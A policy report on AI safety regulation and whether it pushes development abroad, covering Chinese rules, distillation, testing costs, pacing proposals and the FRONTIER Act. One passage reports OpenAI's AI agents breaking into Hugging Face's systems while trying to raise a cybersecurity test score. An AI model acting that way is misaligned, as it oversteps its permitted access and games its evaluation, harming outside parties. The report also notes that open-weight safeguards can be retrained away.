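China regulated AI before the United States or the EU did. It adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on AI-generated images and video in 2022, and on generative AI in 2023. Providers must pass the security assessment that delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot and file their models with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. They conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry.

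That conclusion is fair for this kind of review. But much of the assessment concerns political content. The state also supports the industry with money and data centres, so Chinese developers may have grown quickly despite the burden. The rules leave out most of what a Western AI safety rule would cover. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and exempt companies that only do research or serve customers abroad.

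China's rules have hardly spread by the route Bradford describes. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they have had no reason to comply. But the rules do affect people elsewhere through Chinese models. DeepSeek's published models avoid or slant answers on subjects that are sensitive in China, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that behaviour too. In 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did.

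Siegmann and Anderljung would expect this when a rule affects training. But the effect is easy to undo. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer such questions and published the result within weeks. If one country's safety rules shaped an open-weight model, users elsewhere could presumably remove the safeguards in the same way.

### Rules in twenty middle powers

The 2026 mapping provides the broadest evidence on whether governments copy one another. It covers twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, and examines four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen have provisions in at least three areas, and eleven in all four, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

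The binding provisions usually apply to someone other than the developer, such as a company that uses a model, a bank or an online platform. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions on what people do with an AI system are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system is able to do, so officials must often wait for someone to cause harm before they can act. Four in five of the agencies involved already existed for other purposes.

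Drug patent rules developed differently at a similar stage only because countries faced trade pressure. After the Uruguay Round, India had to create a legally binding "mailbox" for receiving drug patent applications, and it lost a WTO case because it had relied on an administrative instruction alone. Nobody makes trade depend on AI evaluation, so a government can adopt the vocabulary without doing anything more.

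The weak provisions have other possible explanations. A country with no frontier developer has no domestic company to license or inspect, and it may fear that foreign companies will withhold their models if it demands too much. Many of these governments also care more about getting access to computing power and building local industries. AI regulation is also new, and the share of binding rules may rise without outside pressure. Kenya and Nigeria, for instance, are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model providers in the sample.

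### What is known about distillation

Whether a leader's restraint would slow its followers depends on how much they copy its work. The short gaps given earlier, of roughly three to eight months, could result from copying or from Chinese developers being good at their work. Direct evidence about distillation comes mostly from the companies that say others have copied them.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In April a US House committee focused on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably done so. Anthropic published the most specific accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, targeting skills such as programming and using software tools.

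By this report's own estimate, the 16 million exchanges would contain between 16 billion and 80 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text, if each exchange had 1,000 to 5,000. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the copied text would be about 0.1% to 0.5% of that, even if one company had collected all of it.

Copying on this scale could not supply a model's general knowledge, but it could still matter a great deal, because developers teach specific skills in the last stages of training, where they use far less data and good examples are expensive. We therefore cannot tell from the number of exchanges what share of a follower's progress comes from copying. That share determines how much a pause by the leader would achieve.

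In a 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek said that the web pages used to train its V3 model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It denied distilling OpenAI's models on purpose. If indirect copying is common, blocking fraudulent accounts will not end it, since people post AI answers on the public web all the time.

A rough test of restricting access began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. The company hid the raw reasoning from users, partly so that competitors could not train on it. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which did about as well on many tests. DeepSeek had matched the ability in about four months without access to the part of o1's output that would have been most useful to copy.

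This suggests that Chinese developers could keep making progress for some time if American ones gave them less to copy. But OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, which was enough for others to know where to put their effort, and DeepSeek could still see o1's final answers. If the leading developers had stopped before building o1, DeepSeek would have had neither the answers nor the proof that the approach was worth pursuing.

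Some followers now build on Chinese models instead. Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both start from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. An American pause would slow these projects only to the extent that it slowed Alibaba.

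## What follows for different kinds of AI safety rule

Most AI rules so far have been cheap to follow, which may be why few developers have moved to escape them. Governments and companies are now discussing more demanding rules, including limits on how fast developers may use AI to build better AI. How much AI development a rule would push abroad depends on how much it costs to follow, whether it can cover foreign sellers, and whether anyone would notice a breach.

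### What testing costs

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much of the American lead safety rules would use up:

1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, by his estimate. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for one developer to do similar work.
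2. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing would therefore add a thousandth or less.
3. People at AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from staff, complexity and delay. They suggested 1% of training costs in all.
4. Campaigners might next ask for outside audits and chips that report their location, which could add another 1%.
5. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. If each training run cost 2% more, an American developer could afford a run about 9.8 times as big as China's biggest, instead of ten times.

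More generally, if *L* is the lead in the size of training runs and *c* is the extra cost as a share of training, the remaining lead is *L* / (1 + *c*). The lead disappears when *c* reaches *L* − 1. These are original calculations:

| Extra cost of each training run | Lead left, starting from 10 times | Lead left, starting from 2 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 9.80 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 9.09 | 1.82 |
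| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 (no lead) |
| 900% | 1.00 (no lead) | 0.20 |

The twofold lead comes from a projection by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in new computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about 2. A fall from 10 to 2 would shrink the lead as much as a rule that made every training run five times as expensive. Alexander also imagined ten rules that each add 10% to the cost of training. Together they would halve a tenfold lead and eliminate a twofold one.

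Parts of the estimate are weak or out of date. The 1% figure comes from informal conversations. Alexander thought a tenfold lead in computing power was worth one to two years, but on most 2026 measures China trailed by only three to eight months. At his conversion rate, those gaps equal a computing lead of only 1.3 to 4.6 times, and a rule would have to raise training costs by about 30% to 360% to erase it. Testing costs far less than that, so his conclusion about testing still holds.

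His conclusion does not cover delay, however, because a developer that stops for six months loses six months of its lead even if the pause costs little. In 2025 Alexander could point out that most people who wanted a pause wanted a mutual one, but Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed that American law require a wait.

### Five kinds of rule

**Disclosure and testing.** These duties don't stop any activity, so they would push almost nothing abroad. A government can require reports from anyone who sells in its territory, as the EU does. A missing report is easy to spot, but a false one can go unnoticed for years, as Ranbaxy's did. Employees and outside testers are most likely to know that a report is false. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill before the US Congress, would let members of the public report serious incidents confidentially. Officials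 would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's.

**Security of model weights.** A developer has its own reason to guard its weights, since a thief gets the product without paying for the training. It may still spend too little on security, because other people would bear much of the harm from a stolen model. Outsiders can rarely see poor security until after a theft, and customers who use a model online don't have access to the weights, so a regulator would have to rely on audits. Security rules could slow foreign followers, which is why Alexander argues that safety rules might even lengthen the American lead. Better security would not prevent distillation, though, because distillation uses a model's answers.

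**Conditions on release.** A government can require a developer to pass tests before it sells a model, wherever the developer trained it. Rivals that waited for approval have a good reason to report one that did not. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared such rules to aviation safety and wanted the government to be able to block models that fail. But the developer could still sell the model elsewhere in the meantime and use it inside the company. Blocking a model also achieves little if foreign developers already offer the same abilities, as Anthropic said about its own model in June.

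**Limits on open-weight release.** Anyone can see that a developer has published a model, but nobody can recall the copies. An American limit would currently do little, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and American users would download those instead. A limit could matter more for the strongest American models, but their developers already keep them private. The FRONTIER Act does not ban publication, but releasing weights can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment.

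**Limits on the scale or pace of training.** The cost ranges from almost nothing, for a two-week wait, to the whole value of the model, for a ban. Outsiders may be able to detect a huge training run from the data centre, chips and electricity it needs, but they can't see how quickly a company uses its newest model to improve the next one. An importing country can refuse models that broke the limit but can't stop foreigners from training them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that governments agree to halt dangerous advances until developers can make them safely.

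The ratings below are judgements based on the drug and AI evidence, not measurements:

| Rule | Cost relative to training | Can it apply at the point of sale? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who has a reason to report one? | Likely leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing | About 0.1% to 2% | Yes | They can see a missing report but not a false one | Employees, outside testers | Near zero |
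| Security of weights | Unknown, probably a few per cent | Only through audits | Rarely | Employees, and partly the developer | Near zero; may slow followers |
| Conditions on release | Mostly delay, of weeks or months | Yes | Usually | Rivals that waited, customers | Low, except for abilities that foreign models already have |
| Limits on open-weight release | Small, unless the developer's business depends on publishing | Hardly | Yes, at once | Anyone | High while foreign developers keep publishing |
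| Limits on scale or pace of training | From almost nothing to the model's whole value | Only by banning the finished model | Scale partly, pace hardly | Employees, evaluators inside the company, home rivals | 0.15 to 0.5 in the earlier example of a one-year stop; more if it lasts longer |

### Proposals to pace the frontier

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 relies on agreement between governments. Its signatories, more than 1,300 according to the think tank IFP, wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research in particular. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, expected no treaty from the dialogue's September session but urged both sides to begin discussing the speed of development.

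That summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own training, Axios reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the incident as one reason for slowing down. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps in September:

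1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
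3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step depends on either competitors copying Anthropic or a domestic law. Amodei says that job candidates who praise one company's safety practices lead other companies to adopt them, but his evidence is his own experience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that the White House has since recommended similar evaluators for the whole industry. The second and third steps need agreements like those that produced TRIPS, though Amodei does not propose punishing refusal with tariffs.

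The November sequel called for a law with five elements, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

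In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short and wants development to stop. He assumes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days to about 12 to 18 months. The real slowdown would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the waits. Even so, the longer waits could use up a lead of three to eight months.

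Amodei accepts this risk partly because he thinks the United States can hold China back in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. His plan therefore restricts both the leader and the followers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, lead the group sponsoring the FRONTIER Act. It was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

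- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model. It must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and follow it. An outside auditor checks each year that it has done so.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed evaluator, who judges whether the plan is good enough and reports at least every six months.

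If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

The bill relies on access to the American market as well as power over American companies. It covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company that sells to Americans. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, which would probably put it in the top tier. A smaller foreign developer would only have to file model and incident reports. If it had no offices or money in the United States, officials would struggle to collect a fine, and they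 couldn't retrieve weights that Americans had already downloaded.

Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, a growing number of dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) put the draft's threshold for blocking a model in its headline, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. The larger differences concern who decides and who checks. The table draws on the FRONTIER Act, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*:

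| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm that justifies blocking a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary, whose order the company can challenge | A federal court, after the Commerce Department asks it to |
| Who can be an evaluator | Organisations that the government licenses after checking their independence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
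| When evaluators must report an imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Mostly overrides them | Overrides them, and also stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risks |

Hashim quotes a legal expert who expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Under the draft, the court must also consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and the public, but there is no mention of the harm of leaving it on sale. Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in other respects, such as company security and the risks of automated AI research.

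### Whether leading firms would write rules that suit them

Drug companies helped write the patent rules that protected their products, and critics suspect AI companies of something similar. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should not set the pace for an industry his company is leading. Hashim thinks the leaked draft shows Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. The government had switched off Anthropic's newest models in June, so the company had a reason to want a court to check the Commerce Department's power over it.

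O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believes the signatories he knows are sincere. They may be, but a sincere company can still write a rule in its own favour.

Drug companies wanted a rule that restrained copiers, whereas a wait before using a new frontier model restrains the company that has the model. By waiting voluntarily, Anthropic gives up early use of its new models while its rivals keep early use of theirs. A legal wait for every American developer would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage, because its American rivals would have to wait too. Investors did not seem worried by the voluntary wait. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though other news may have moved them.

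The leaked draft is better evidence for the critics, but Anthropic said within days that it would revise the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. Campaigners for cheap medicines waited more than seven years after governments signed TRIPS for a comparable success, the Doha Declaration.

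### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed principles that many governments could accept. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In 2027, Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and the EU, and will seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

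Rules on disclosure and independent checks cause little leakage, so governments could agree on them for much the same reasons that drug regulators agreed on testing standards. But Burnham's main worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Preventing that could require limits on training, and countries gain more by ignoring those limits than by ignoring rules on disclosure and checks. Britain has not offered trade benefits for joining or threatened penalties for staying out.

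According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. That order suits a country with a small share of the world's AI market, because it would gain little from a strict rule of its own.

### How fast rules and models change

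The TRIPS talks opened in September 1986, and India began granting product patents on drugs in January 2005, more than 18 years later. AI changes much faster. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) measures models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours by November. If the trend held for another year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

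More than 60 such doublings would fit into the time TRIPS took to bind India. Nobody can sensibly extend the trend that far, so negotiators on the same timetable could not know what kind of AI their treaty would govern. Task length is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a model can become much better at programming without improving as much at, for example, helping to make a weapon.

National laws are quicker, but they still lag behind AI progress. The FRONTIER Act would give officials up to 180 days to write rules for licensing evaluators. The largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire one, so their duty might begin about 18 months after the bill became law. In that time, task length would double five times, a 32-fold increase. Governments can act against their own companies within hours, as the United States did with its order on Anthropic's models,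 but such an order leaves foreign developers free to continue.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid some of the delays in TRIPS, which had to bring in dozens of countries. A limit on frontier training would at first need only the few countries with the developers and chips to reach it, above all the United States and China. Governments could also work out how to verify a limit before they agree on one, as IFP recommends. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
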